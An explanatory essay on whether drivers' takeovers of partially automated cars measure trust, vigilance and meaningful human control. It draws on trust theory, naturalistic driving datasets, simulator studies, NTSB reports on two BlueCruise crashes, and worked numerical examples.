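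Some causes of takeovers are easier to tell apart from a log than others. An analyst can usually distinguish a turn at a junction from driving straight on, because the car's path is very different. Telling a planned lane change from a reactive one is much harder, even for experts with video. An accidental nudge and a deliberate small correction may produce identical torque.

The direction of causation is also hard to establish. *Modeling Driver-Automation Interaction using A Naturalistic Multimodal Driving Dataset* (2022) analysed 98 trips by two Autopilot drivers and concluded that even small steering-wheel rotations and speed changes cause disengagements. But a steering angle alone does not show who turned the wheel. A small rotation just before a disengagement could be an unwelcome movement by the automation or the start of the driver's takeover.

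More signals would resolve some of these cases. The planned route would show whether an exit was coming up, and a record of button presses would identify cancellations that currently look like system exits. ADAS-TO already includes the text of alerts from openpilot, which might help identify disengagements that began with a warning. But the most direct way to learn why drivers intervened is still to have them explain each intervention shortly afterward, as drivers did at Porsche.

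## Do takeovers measure trust?

A takeover count can measure trust only indirectly, because it records what drivers do rather than what they feel. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, a distinction many driving researchers still use in the same terms. In that account, trust matters when the person is both vulnerable and uncertain.

People tend to rely on automation they trust and reject automation they don't, so takeovers should partly reflect trust. How much they do depends on what else affects the driver's decision.

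### Between the attitude and the action

Lee and See place trust in a chain that runs from beliefs to attitudes, then to intentions and behaviour. For example, a driver believes from experience that her car's automation handles motorway bends well, so she trusts it in bends, intends to use it on tomorrow's journey, and switches it on. Even if her trust is high, she may not use the automation, because she has no time to engage it or because engaging it is more trouble than it is worth. Lee and See also list workload, awareness of the situation and self-confidence among the factors that affect reliance separately from trust.

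The takeover formula from Korkmaz and Bıyık, Φ(benefit − c), shows why these influences are hard to separate. Trust mainly affects what the driver expects from the automation, while self-confidence affects the value drivers place on their own steering. The benefit is the difference between the two. Four imaginary drivers in the same situation might look like this, again in arbitrary units:

| Driver | Value of own steering | Expected from the automation | Effort (c) | Chance of a takeover |
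|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| Distrustful | 4 | 2 | 1 | 84% |
| Very sure of their own skill | 5 | 3 | 1 | 84% |
| Distrustful but tired | 4 | 2 | 2 | 50% |

The skilled driver trusts the car as much as the ordinary driver does, but takes over as often as the distrustful one. The tired driver distrusts the car, but because of tiredness this does not show at all in how often they take over. Even with a complete and accurate record of takeovers, an analyst could not tell who trusted the car without also knowing how skilled and how tired each driver was.

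Instructions have a similar effect. The instructions that the Delft and Porsche researchers gave could have changed how often the drivers intervened without changing their opinion of the car.

Some researchers define trust differently, which changes the answer. The most widely used definition at the time of Lee and See's review came from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, who call trust a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. Others define trust as the behaviour itself. By that definition, a driver who grabs the wheel has stopped trusting the car, whatever they were feeling. Lee and See object that this confuses the effects of trust with those of workload and other influences on behaviour. Their objection is convincing for driving, because under the behavioural definition even a routine takeover at a motorway exit would be a loss of trust.

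### The case for using takeovers

Takeovers still have advantages over questionnaires. The car can record them on every trip for years without interrupting the driver, while a questionnaire gives only a few readings. In Delft, for example, participants rated their trust with a single question after each drive. If someone's trust fell sharply when the motorcycle appeared and recovered by the end, the rating would not show when either change happened.

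*Trust in Automated Vehicles*, an editorial introducing a collection of research papers, recommends always pairing questionnaires with measures that can capture short-term changes in trust. One such measure it mentions is how much drivers turn to other tasks while the automation is on. Takeovers are another obvious candidate, with the advantage that each one has a time stamp.

People may also report more trust in a system than they show when driving. They may want to please the experimenter, or may never have thought about how much they trust the car until someone asked. If a driver praises the automation but keeps braking before it can, the researcher has some reason to doubt the praise.

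Takeovers can also show which part of the automation a driver distrusts. Feng (2026) warns in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* that a general trust rating may obscure differences between a vehicle's capabilities. She is writing about future cars that combine conversation, advice and driving, but the point also applies to current cars. A driver who always takes over the braking but never the steering probably trusts the steering more, which a single overall rating would not show.

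### What experiments have found

One test of trust is named after the trust fall, a team-building exercise in which a person falls backwards and relies on colleagues to catch them. Forty-two people aged 18 to 74 took a driving version of it in a full-car simulator. They first learned what the automation could do by going through five situations, such as roadworks and a road without lane markings. The automation handled most of these situations for half of the participants, while the other half had to step in more often. Then another car cut in front of them. The automation always avoided the collision, and the experimenters designed the scene so that participants could not hit the other car. Because nobody needed to act, the experimenters could interpret leaving the automation in control as trust and taking over as distrust.

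Seventeen of the 21 people with the less capable automation took evasive action, compared with 13 of the 21 with the more capable automation. That difference is in the expected direction, but in groups this small it could easily be due to chance. The two groups' scores on the trust questionnaire did not clearly differ either.

Of the 30 participants who intervened, 15 also reported that they had expected the car to handle the situation by itself. They answered after the event, so some may have adjusted their expectation to fit what they had just seen. Even so, classifying all 15 as distrustful would be odd, because many people brake when a car suddenly cuts in, before they have had time to form a view of the automation.

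*Do you trust me?*, by contrast, treats the absence of takeovers as evidence of trust. Participants rode for a couple of hours on public roads in a car that appeared to drive itself, but an experimenter in the back seat was steering while adaptive cruise control managed the speed. When a hazard suddenly came into view and the car swerved around it, most participants did not intervene. The researchers concluded from this that the drivers trusted the system, although they had not used a trust questionnaire. They cited earlier work in which people with lower trust were more likely to take over during critical manoeuvres, and people with higher trust took longer to respond or did nothing.

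Those earlier findings support a link between trust and takeovers, but they are not enough to justify the conclusion, which also depends on how often distrustful drivers do nothing. Suppose that half of all drivers trust the car and that 95% of them do nothing during a swerve. If only 20% of distrustful drivers do nothing, a driver who does nothing is about 83% likely to be a trusting one. But a swerve may be over before anyone can respond. If 70% of distrustful drivers also do nothing, the probability falls to about 58%, barely better than the 50% the researcher started with.

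Slower manoeuvres give people more time to act on their opinion of the car. In *Trust in Automated Parking Systems*, de Visser, Phillips and colleagues had participants park a Tesla Model X both by hand and with its Autopark feature. They recorded interventions alongside self-reported trust, workload, and eye and head movements, so they did not have to infer trust from interventions alone. Participants trusted the car more when it parked parallel to the kerb than at a right angle to it, and the right-angle manoeuvre was less efficient than parking by hand. In a separate survey, owners of cars with automated parking also reported using the parallel version more. The findings on reported trust, performance and use were therefore consistent, which is much stronger evidence than any one of them alone.

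### Trust and use in surveys

Surveys of people who own partially automated cars generally find that those who trust the system more also use it more. *Trust in Autonomous Vehicles* (Dikmen and Burns, 2017) surveyed Tesla drivers and found that trust in Autopilot and Summon (which moves the parked car without anyone at the wheel) correlated with how often drivers used them. Trust also correlated with how much drivers thought they knew about the systems and how easy the systems had been to learn.

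*Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars* used an online questionnaire and a statistical model to test several possible influences on use of the automation at the same time. Trust significantly affected use, but so did how useful respondents expected the automation to be, how engaged they were in driving, and how much they did other things at the wheel. Feeling safe influenced use only through trust. This fits Lee and See's account, in which trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it.

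Both surveys concern use, so they provide little evidence about takeovers, since someone can use the automation every day and still take over constantly. The answers about trust and use also came from the same people in the same questionnaire, and an owner who is enthusiastic about the car may report high levels of both.

Even with a fairly strong correlation between trust and reliance, predictions about an individual driver could be far off. The table shows how often the more trusting of two randomly chosen drivers would also rely on the car more, assuming both measures are normally distributed.

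| Correlation between trust and reliance | Share of variation in common | Pairs in which the more trusting driver relies more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 80% |

With a correlation of 0.5 between trust and reliance, ranking two drivers' trust by their reliance would be wrong a third of the time, compared with half the time for guessing. Averages of large groups would be more dependable, provided the groups do not differ in other ways that affect reliance.

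### Drivers who never switch the automation on

In Lee and See's terms, "disuse" means rejecting automation that could help, and "misuse" means relying on it when one should not. Their example of disuse is that some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers. A driver who rejects automated driving in the same way never turns it on, so never takes over from it.

*BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of everyday driving, can show this side of reliance because it records when drivers switch the automation on as well as when they take over. It uses the same kind of windscreen device as ADAS-TO, but the two datasets' recordings do not overlap, and BATON adds a camera facing the driver. The full dataset covers 173 drivers and 204.9 hours. The automation was on for 49.0% of the time the cars were moving, so for about half of that time a takeover was impossible because the automation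 was already off.

The researchers analysed a fixed subset of 565 trips by 150 drivers. In 125 of those trips, the automation was on for less than ten seconds in total:

| Type of trip | Trips | Hours | Switch-ons | Takeovers | Takeovers per hour of driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| openpilot steering with the car's own cruise control | 409 | 128.0 | 1,728 | 1,726 | 13.5 |
| The car's own systems only | 31 | 11.7 | 69 | 63 | 5.4 |
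| Almost no automation | 125 | 22.4 | 3 | 4 | 0.2 |

Few takeovers do not necessarily mean high trust. The drivers on the 125 almost fully manual trips had the fewest takeovers in the dataset because they rarely used the automation. Some of them may have distrusted it, though they could equally have been driving through side streets where it was of little use. Counting takeovers per hour of automated driving would avoid ranking these drivers as the most trusting, but the rate cannot be calculated for a driver who never switches the system on.

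Adding the number of switch-ons does not help much. The subset contains 1,800 switch-ons and 1,793 takeovers, and the two totals are almost bound to match because each stretch of automated driving starts with a switch-on and ends with a takeover. The time between these events is more useful. For example, two drivers could each take over ten times in an hour. If the first switches the automation back on after five seconds each time, the car drives itself for about 59 minutes. If the second waits five minutes each time, the car drives itself for about ten. The first driver relies on the automation about six times as much as the second, despite the same number of takeovers.

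Reliance can also be partial. For 16.3% of the driving time in the subset, only the steering or only the speed control was active. Lee and See call trust in a particular function "functionally specific". A driver who leaves the speed control on but steers by hand may be showing this kind of trust, although some cars also switch off one function by themselves. BATON treats the car as automated if either function is on, so it does not count switching off only the steering as a takeover.

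Drivers also seem to differ more in their decisions to switch the automation on than in the signs of a takeover. Wang and colleagues trained computer models to predict switch-ons within the next three seconds and scored them from 0 to 1, with higher scores for catching more events with fewer false alarms. Scores were about 0.2 higher when the models had been trained on earlier trips by the same drivers. For detecting takeovers, the gain was only about 0.05.

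This does not mean that switch-ons measure trust better than takeovers. Nearly all the drivers used their own car, so the models may have learned how each car behaves as much as how each driver does. The takeover models' input also included the driver's first movements on the wheel and pedals, which are probably similar across drivers. But researchers interested in differences between people would lose useful data if they ignored when drivers choose to switch the automation on.

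When the researchers hid those first movements and had the models predict takeovers at least a second ahead, the models did little better than guessing. The best scored 0.070, against 0.035 for guessing. If drivers become visibly uneasy before they take over, these models could not detect this from the cabin images or the car's signals. An analyst can't easily use such recordings to distinguish a nervous takeover from a routine one.

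BATON contains no trust ratings, so it cannot show whether takeovers measure trust. Its sample is also unrepresentative, because many of the drivers bought a device to extend their car's automation, and five of the 150 account for 31% of the hours.

### Drivers who hold back

Drivers who trust the automation too much also take over rarely. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Judged by takeovers alone, the crew and the automation would have appeared to work well together. Car drivers who trust too much can likewise crash without intervening.

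Some drivers hold off taking over out of curiosity. *Group trust dynamics during a risky driving experience* recorded the conversations of people travelling together in a Tesla Model X. In ten of the groups (56%), people talked about trying things out to see how the car would react. One driver let Autopilot steer through a sharp bend as another vehicle passed in the opposite lane. The driver did not grab the wheel but stayed ready to stop it from turning too far. This suggests partial trust, since a driver who fully trusted the car would not have needed to be ready, and one who distrusted it would probably have taken over. A log of takeovers would not capture this, because it would record only that the driver did not take over.

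### Drivers who often step in

Frequent takeovers may come from drivers who understand the car well. Trust is calibrated if it matches what the automation can do. In Lee and See's terms, a driver overtrusts the car if their trust exceeds its abilities and distrusts it if their trust falls short of them. A driver with calibrated trust will take over often on a road with many situations that the car handles badly. De Visser and colleagues concluded that automated parking was error-prone but that drivers' trust in it was calibrated.

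Drivers can trust a car highly even when its automation often fails. Dikmen reports in a thesis that automation failures were common among the Tesla drivers surveyed, but that these drivers were comfortable dealing with them and had high trust in the car. They may have trusted the car to do certain things well and trusted themselves to handle the rest.

A single count of takeovers can hide the difference between good and bad changes in trust. Suppose that in a month a driver meets 100 situations that worry them but that the car would handle, and five situations that the car would not handle.

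| Driver | Takes over when the car would cope | Takes over when it would not | Total takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 30 of 100 | 3 of 5 | 33 |
| Later, after coming to trust the car more in general | 15 of 100 | 2 of 5 | 17 |
| Later, after learning where the car is weak | 15 of 100 | 4 of 5 | 19 |

The number of takeovers falls by almost the same amount in both cases. The driver with more general trust now misses three of the five dangerous situations, while the driver who has learned the car's weaknesses misses only one. The second driver's trust has higher "resolution", Lee and See's term for how precisely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. A takeover count can't measure resolution unless someone has worked out which takeovers were necessary.

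Drivers may also intervene more because doing so feels safe. With the Ford and Nissan systems described earlier, a driver who steers around a pothole expects the car to accept the correction and then continue. That expectation is a kind of trust, and it probably makes small corrections more frequent. A driver who fears that the system will switch off or pull the wheel back may not intervene.

A virtual-reality experiment with 36 people riding in a simulated fully automated car gave weak evidence of the opposite effect. Those who liked having optional control buttons trusted the car more and intervened somewhat less, although the difference in interventions was not statistically significant. Knowing that they could intervene may have reduced their need to. The participants had no duty to supervise the car, however, so a Level 2 driver might respond quite differently.

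### When a change in takeovers is good evidence

An experimenter can remove many of these ambiguities by keeping everything except trust as constant as possible. This includes making the automation behave the same way whatever the participant does. In *The future of mobility-as-a-service*, participants rode in simulators of an automated car and a small automated vehicle for pavements. The experimenters told participants that the vehicles were completely reliable but that they should still monitor the driving. The simulators recorded each person's "intent to takeover" without responding to it.

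The advantage of this design is that everyone experiences the same ride, so intervening early cannot spare one person a later fright that another has to sit through. People also cannot avoid being counted by leaving the automation off. However, the design is less realistic because participants knew that their intervention would have no effect. Someone who would hesitate to grab the wheel on a real road can signal a wish to do so without consequence, and someone else may not bother to signal.

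The experimenter then needs to change trust without changing the driving task. For example, half of the participants, chosen at random, could read beforehand that the car has an excellent record, while the others read a more cautious description. Both groups would then do the same drive, with the same instructions, traffic and steering-wheel resistance. If the first group takes over less often, trust is a plausible reason. Körber and colleagues studied trust promotion and takeover performance, and the review *Trust, risk perception, and intention to use autonomous vehicles* summarises their lesson as a warning that overtrust can make people perform worse.

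The introduction must not suggest what participants should do. If the cautious version also tells people to "be ready to take over", any extra takeovers may only show that they followed the instruction. Asking both groups to rate their trust before the drive would help check this. If both the ratings and the takeovers differ in the expected direction, the results are consistent with trust as the explanation. If only the takeovers differ, the introduction may have changed something else, such as how closely people watched the road.

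It also helps to include both events that the automation handles and events that it does not. A general increase in trust should reduce takeovers in both, while better calibrated trust should reduce unnecessary takeovers and preserve or increase necessary ones. The events should develop slowly enough for people to decide whether to take over, since responses to a sudden cut-in or swerve may depend mostly on reflexes.

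A carmaker that compares takeovers before and after a software update has almost none of these controls. The update may have made the car brake earlier, which gives drivers fewer reasons to intervene even if they trust it no more than before. The count also leaves out drivers who have stopped using the automation. To find out whether trust has changed, the company could survey a random sample of its drivers, including those who no longer use the system.

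## Do takeovers show that the driver is in control?

A deliberate takeover shows that the driver was in control on that occasion, at least in the limited sense that the driver noticed something, acted and overrode the automation. Even a takeover at a motorway exit shows that the driver was awake, knew how to override the system and could do so. However, a takeover count includes only the occasions when the driver acted, so a driver who corrects the car twenty times and misses a twenty-first danger has the same count as one who corrects it twenty times and misses nothing.

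### Takeovers as evidence of vigilance

In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, Fridman and colleagues (2019) at MIT used takeovers to assess whether Tesla drivers were still supervising their cars. They examined 18,928 Autopilot disengagements in everyday driving. Annotators looked around each one for a "tricky situation", meaning a challenging scenario on the road, and found 8,729 such situations. They then judged whether the driver had anticipated the situation or responded to it in time, and discussed each case until they agreed. They classified the driver as "functionally vigilant" in every case.

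Functional vigilance has two parts: detecting the signals that matter, and choosing sensibly when to drive and when to let the car drive. A driver who switches Autopilot off before some roadworks is therefore being vigilant even if the car would have coped. According to Rei, in *MIT Study*, a summary on the technology site Slashdot, drivers anticipated 90.6% of the tricky situations and responded quickly to another 4.5%. The remaining 4.9% were classed as "other", and none involved a slow response or a missed detection. (The summary gives a slightly lower total of 8,682 situations.)

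One participant commented below the summary that many of their disengagements happened because Autopilot handled some situations badly, such as coming over the crest of a rise. A takeover count does capture this kind of informed supervision.

The main problem is that the researchers selected events by looking for disengagements, so they missed any case where a driver overlooked a hazard and never took over from Autopilot. Their method could still have detected late takeovers, and it is reassuring that the annotators found none.

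The amount of driving was also too small to rule out rare failures. Participants drove 323,384 miles, about 112,500 of them (34.8%) on Autopilot. If serious misses occur at a constant rate, seeing none in those 112,500 miles is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as about one per 37,500 miles. This limit assumes that the researchers would have noticed every miss.

The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users*, a critical article whose author admits to an earlier falling-out with Fridman, raises further doubts about the sample. Some participants borrowed cars from MIT after passing criminal and driving record checks, and received more training than a normal buyer. Others drove their own Teslas and had volunteered through flyers, forums and word of mouth. All the cars had cameras inside. Fridman and his co-authors acknowledged that the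 drivers were unusually interested in technology, that the sample included no teenagers and that vigilance might decline over a longer period.

They also suggested that Autopilot's flaws may have helped to keep drivers alert. If so, drivers might become less vigilant as the system improves.

Evidence about where drivers look is less encouraging. The Independent quotes MIT researchers who found that drivers looked less at the road and more at things unrelated to driving before disengaging Autopilot than afterwards. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* simulates such glances using 290 non-critical takeovers. This does not contradict Fridman and colleagues, since drivers may look away when little is happening and look back in time. But a timely takeover is poor evidence that the driver was watching the road a minute earlier.

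### Interventions made and missed

Suppose Clara and Mark each meet 220 situations while their cars are driving themselves. The driver needs to intervene in 20 of them, and the automation would handle the other 200.

| Situation | What the driver does | What a takeover log contains | Clara | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention needed | Takes over | A takeover | 18 | 5 |
| Intervention needed | Does nothing | No takeover | 2 | 15 |
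| No intervention needed | Takes over | A takeover | 2 | 15 |
| No intervention needed | Does nothing | No takeover | 198 | 185 |
| **Total takeovers** | | | **20** | **20** |

Clara and Mark take over the same number of times, but Clara acts in 90% of dangerous situations and misses two, while Mark acts in 25% and misses 15.

Psychologists use a measure called d′ ("d-prime") to describe how well somebody tells two kinds of situation apart:

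d′ = z(share of needed interventions made) − z(share of harmless situations with a takeover)

Here z is the inverse of Φ, the cumulative normal distribution in the takeover formula, so z(0.5) is 0. A driver with a d′ of 0 takes over equally often whether or not it is necessary. Clara takes over in 1% of harmless situations, so her d′ is 1.28 + 2.33 = 3.61. Mark takes over in 7.5% of them, so his d′ is −0.67 + 1.44 = 0.77. The number 20 alone is not enough to calculate either d′.

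An unneeded takeover can still be the right decision, because the driver has to act before knowing whether the car will fail. Missing a real danger is usually far worse than interrupting the automation for a few seconds. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the driver should take over whenever the chance that the car will fail exceeds 1 in 101, or about 1%. Most of a sensible driver's takeovers could then turn out to be unnecessary. Clara would have been a safer supervisor if she had taken over in all 20 dangerous situations and 40 harmless ones, even though only a third of those takeovers would have been needed.

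Professional test drivers of self-driving cars work in much this way. The US Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) notes that some test drivers in California disengaged the automation out of an "abundance of caution". Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us* explains that companies train these drivers to disengage if they feel at all uncomfortable. It recommends Waymo's practice of replaying each case in a simulator to see what would have happened if the driver had not taken over.

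Replays can separate needed takeovers from unneeded ones if the simulated road users behave realistically. But if the company replays only takeovers, it cannot find cases where the driver should have taken over but didn't. To find those, somebody would have to search the driving in which the automation stayed on. Most of these cases probably end harmlessly, as when a car drifts across the centre line on an empty road, so there is no damage or takeover to identify them by.

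### Eyes on the road and hands on the wheel

Experiments can reveal missed interventions because the researchers decide in advance when the driver needs to act. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes three test-track experiments at Volvo Cars with 106 drivers in total. The drivers were supposed to supervise highly reliable automation. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag.

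Twenty-one of 76 drivers (28%) crashed into the object while looking at it. Reminders to supervise kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but neither the reminders nor explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's responsibility prevented these crashes. The 95% confidence interval for the crash rate is about 19% to 39%. The rate might be different on a real road, since drivers may feel safer on a test track and a garbage bag does not look very dangerous.

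Victor and colleagues conclude that these drivers saw the object but did not understand that they had to act. This fits the takeover formula, since a driver who is confident that the car is about to brake sees little to gain from braking first. If the car doesn't brake, the driver may find out too late to stop.

*Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* reached a similar conclusion from a simulator study. It found drivers generally unsuited to monitoring partial automation if they have to spot a dangerous malfunction by comparing what the car does with what it should do. It proposes that the car warn the driver of a possible malfunction before entering a bend, or at the latest within 1.74 seconds, the study's upper limit for a steering reaction. But the car cannot give such a warning if the failure is truly silent.

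### Two fatal crashes with BlueCruise

On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary Honda at 74.7 mph on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later, another Mach-E hit a stationary car in Philadelphia at 72.4 mph, killing two people. Both Fords were using the hands-free mode of BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system. The US National Transportation Safety Board found no recorded braking or steering by the driver or the system before either impact. Its report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), describes these missed interventions in unusual detail.

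In San Antonio, the driver was glancing between the road and the central screen, where he was following directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked ahead three times, for at most 0.4 seconds in total. The car had alerted him to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact. But its monitoring system restarted its five-second timer after any forward glance of at least 0.2 seconds, so it classed him as attentive until the impact. A woman driving ahead of him without automation had seen the Honda and changed lanes in time.

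Ford's data for the same trip show several changes between manual driving, adaptive cruise control and BlueCruise, but not whether the driver or the system made each change. If the driver made some of them, an analyst who counted takeovers might have credited him with active supervision. He had also responded within two seconds to each of two hands-on-wheel alerts in a recording that ended about five and a half minutes before the crash.

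The NTSB attributed the San Antonio crash to distraction and overreliance on the automation. In Philadelphia, it found that the driver was impaired by alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and probably distracted by her phone. She was also driving about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. The Philadelphia crash is weaker evidence about supervision, because a drunk driver might well have hit the stationary cars without automation.

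Ford designed its adaptive cruise control not to slow down at speeds above 65 mph for vehicles that its sensors had never detected moving. The owner's manual warned that the function was not a collision avoidance system, but did not mention this limit. Ford told the investigators that it wanted to avoid sudden braking when the sensors mistook signs and bridges for vehicles. Tesla drivers gave needless braking as one reason for taking over. A design choice like Ford's could therefore reduce the number of takeovers while leaving drivers to notice and handle a rarer, more dangerous situation by themselves.

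Two investigations cannot show how often drivers miss a necessary takeover, and manufacturers may not know either. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash about two weeks later from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later from the NTSB. The NTSB recommended that regulators require cars with partial automation to record how the system was operating and notify the manufacturer of serious crashes.

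### The seconds after a takeover

A driver who does intervene may not have dealt with the danger by the time the automation switches off. In the 2,031 ADAS-TO takeovers mentioned earlier, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead, and in 78.5% of them the time to collision reached its lowest value after the switch-off. Wang and Zhou found that when drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

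Most of these situations were not close calls. Across all takeovers with a suitable measurement, the median lowest time to collision fell from 12.8 seconds before the switch-off to 8.7 seconds after it. But in the cases reviewers had labelled as rapid closing, the median lowest value after the takeover was 2.5 seconds, and 40% had a lowest value below 2 seconds.

It would be easy to conclude that drivers made things worse, but a falling time to collision is what one would expect even from a driver who responds well. Wang and Zhou give the rate at which it changes while the car is closing in:

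change per second = −1 + (gap × relative braking ÷ closing speed²)

Relative braking is how much harder the car brakes than the vehicle ahead. With no relative braking, the time to collision falls by one second every second. It rises only when relative braking exceeds the square of the closing speed divided by the gap.

Suppose a car is 30 m behind a vehicle that moves at a steady speed, and is closing at 5 m/s. The driver takes over and immediately begins to brake, increasing the braking by 1 m/s² every second:

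| Time since switch-off | Braking | Closing speed | Gap | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m/s² | 5.0 m/s | 30.0 m | 6.0 s |
| 0.5 s | 0.5 m/s² | 4.9 m/s | 27.5 m | 5.6 s |
| 1.0 s | 1.0 m/s² | 4.5 m/s | 25.2 m | 5.6 s |
| 1.5 s | 1.5 m/s² | 3.9 m/s | 23.1 m | 6.0 s |
| 2.0 s | 2.0 m/s² | 3.0 m/s | 21.3 m | 7.1 s |

The time to collision is lowest after about 0.8 seconds. If the automation had been approaching at a constant speed until the takeover, this case would belong with the 78.5%, even though the driver braked immediately. If the automation had stayed on and kept the same speed, the time to collision after two seconds would have been 4.0 seconds instead of 7.1.

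The recordings also cannot rule out that the automation was about to brake harder than the driver did. Drivers tend to take over when a situation is deteriorating, so lower values would often follow regardless of who was driving. The 1.2 seconds is the lowest point of an average curve, so it is a poor estimate of any one driver's reaction time.

The recordings show that the danger can continue after the automation is switched off. Wang and Zhou treated a conflict as resolved once the time to collision had been back at its earlier level, or the car had stopped closing in, for at least a second. They estimated that half of the 2,031 cases were resolved within 2.1 seconds and about three-quarters within five.

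Drivers who take over may also do worse than if they had been steering all along. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes an experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which people avoided an obstacle either while driving manually or after a period of automatic steering. Those who had just taken over strayed further sideways and had a shorter time to collision. This comparison is with manual driving, so it does not suggest that they should have left the automation on.

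### Partial overrides

A driver can override one part of the automation and leave the rest running. The most common example is pressing the accelerator while the car continues to steer. If a driver using BlueCruise hands-free accelerates beyond 80 mph, the automation stays on but switches to a mode that requires hands on the wheel.

Partial overrides complicate the question of who is in control because speed and steering depend on each other. For example, a car's automated steering might manage a sideways acceleration (speed² ÷ radius) of up to 3 m/s². On a bend with a radius of 200 m, sideways acceleration is 2 m/s² at 20 m/s, and the car follows the lane. If the driver presses the accelerator and reaches 25 m/s, it rises to about 3.1 m/s² and the car begins to run wide. The car leaves its lane because of the combination of the driver's chosen speed and the automation's chosen path.

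In this example, a log with a single on/off status may contain no takeover. If the log has separate entries for steering and speed, an analyst can at least see that the driver had taken over one of them. The driver may not think of steering and speed separately, and could reasonably assume that a car that is still steering can handle the bend.

### Tracking and tracing

The theory of meaningful human control requires more than the ability to override the automation. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions, on which George and colleagues base their experiment. The tracking condition requires that the system follow the relevant people's reasons, and the tracing condition requires that responsibility lead back to a person.

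The relevant people can include lawmakers, road authorities and manufacturers as well as the driver. A driver may want to get home quickly while the road authority wants everybody to slow down for roadworks. George and colleagues call the driver's reasons "proximal" and those of people less directly involved in the driving "distal".

On the face of it, a car that never needs an override could satisfy both conditions. If it gives cyclists as much room as its driver wants and keeps to the speed limit, it follows the relevant reasons without correction. If the driver or the manufacturer knowingly answers for how it behaves, responsibility is traceable too. Requiring overrides as proof of control would mean requiring evidence that the car sometimes gets things wrong.

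The objection is that a spotless record can have other causes. Victor and colleagues describe an irony of automation, in which drivers pay less attention as the automation improves and become less able to take back control. After months of faultless automated driving, the driver held responsible may no longer recognise when to act, as happened on the test track after only half an hour. Tracing responsibility for a crash then leads to a person, but arguably one who had little chance of preventing it.

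A car can also go without overrides because it responds to the wrong reasons. Before the Philadelphia crash, Ford's BlueCruise maintained about 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. The driver did not need to override it to go that fast, and the road authority had no way to override it. The NTSB named Ford's poor integration of its speed-limit function with BlueCruise as a contributing cause of the crash.

The objection shows that drivers must be able to recognise a failure and act in time, but not that overrides are necessary. Researchers can test this ability by giving drivers failures to catch. If drivers catch them in time, the car could be under meaningful human control even if no one overrides it in ordinary use.

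Whether frequent overrides mean that the tracking condition has failed depends on whether the system includes the driver. If the system is only the car, every necessary correction shows that the car failed to follow the driver's reasons. If the driver is part of the system, a successful correction is how the system follows them. The second view suits Level 2 better because the design assumes a supervising driver. On that view, a car whose driver brakes for every red light can still be under meaningful human control, as long as the driver does so reliably.

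Even then, an override may serve the driver's reasons at the expense of other people's. The Porsche commuters who raised the set speed above the legal limit were clearly in control of their cars, but the cars had been tracking the lawmakers' reasons until the commuters stepped in. Tracking alone does not settle whose reasons should prevail.

Frequent overrides can make tracing easier, because a driver who has just steered is clearly involved in what the car does next. But tracing can be harder if control passes between the driver and the car several times in a few seconds, or if the driver controls the speed while the car steers. In those cases, investigators need precise records. In the San Antonio crash, the module that should have stored what BlueCruise detected beforehand recorded nothing about the crash, possibly because the impact cut its power.

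Researchers have also assessed meaningful human control by analysing crashes and interviewing drivers. Suryana, Nordhoff and Calvert (2025), for example, used interviews with 103 Tesla users. George and colleagues object that crash analyses miss the moment-to-moment interaction between driver and car, and that the interview questions were not designed to measure meaningful human control. Unlike a log of everyday takeovers, their simulator also lets researchers count the drives on which a participant failed to avoid the motorcycle.

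## Can takeover rates be compared between drivers, cars and companies?

A fair comparison of takeovers first has to account for how far the automation drove. Suppose Eva and Tom each drive 100 km. Eva uses the automation for 10 km and takes over once, while Tom uses it for 90 km and takes over nine times. Tom has nine times as many takeovers, but both took over once per 10 km of automated driving.

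Other denominators change the comparison again. In the table, Eva makes ten short trips and uses the system in town at 50 km/h, while Tom makes one long trip and uses it on the motorway at 100 km/h.

| Takeovers | Eva | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Per trip | 0.1 | 9 |
| Per 100 km driven | 1 | 9 |
| Per 10 km engaged | 1 | 1 |
| Per hour engaged | 5 | 10 |

None of these rates is wrong, but they suit different purposes. Someone studying how often automation interrupts a person's driving might reasonably use the total distance driven. The engaged distance is usually better for judging the automation itself, because drivers can take over only while the system is engaged. But that rate still depends on where drivers choose to engage it. Tom's motorway kilometres were probably easier than Eva's in town, so equal rates could mean that her car performed better or that she was slower to correct it.

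Eva's rate is also much less certain than Tom's, because it is based on one takeover and his on nine. If takeovers happen independently and at a constant average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how much counts vary by chance. For a count of one, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying average runs from about 0.025 to 5.6. Eva's true rate could therefore be between one takeover per 1.8 km and one per 400 km. Tom's range is narrower, from one per 5.3 km to one per 22 km.

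### When a few drivers supply most of the takeovers

Takeovers by the same driver are not really independent, because they share that driver's habits, commute and car. If Tom corrects the steering at the same badly marked slip road every morning, a researcher learns little more from five of those takeovers than from one.

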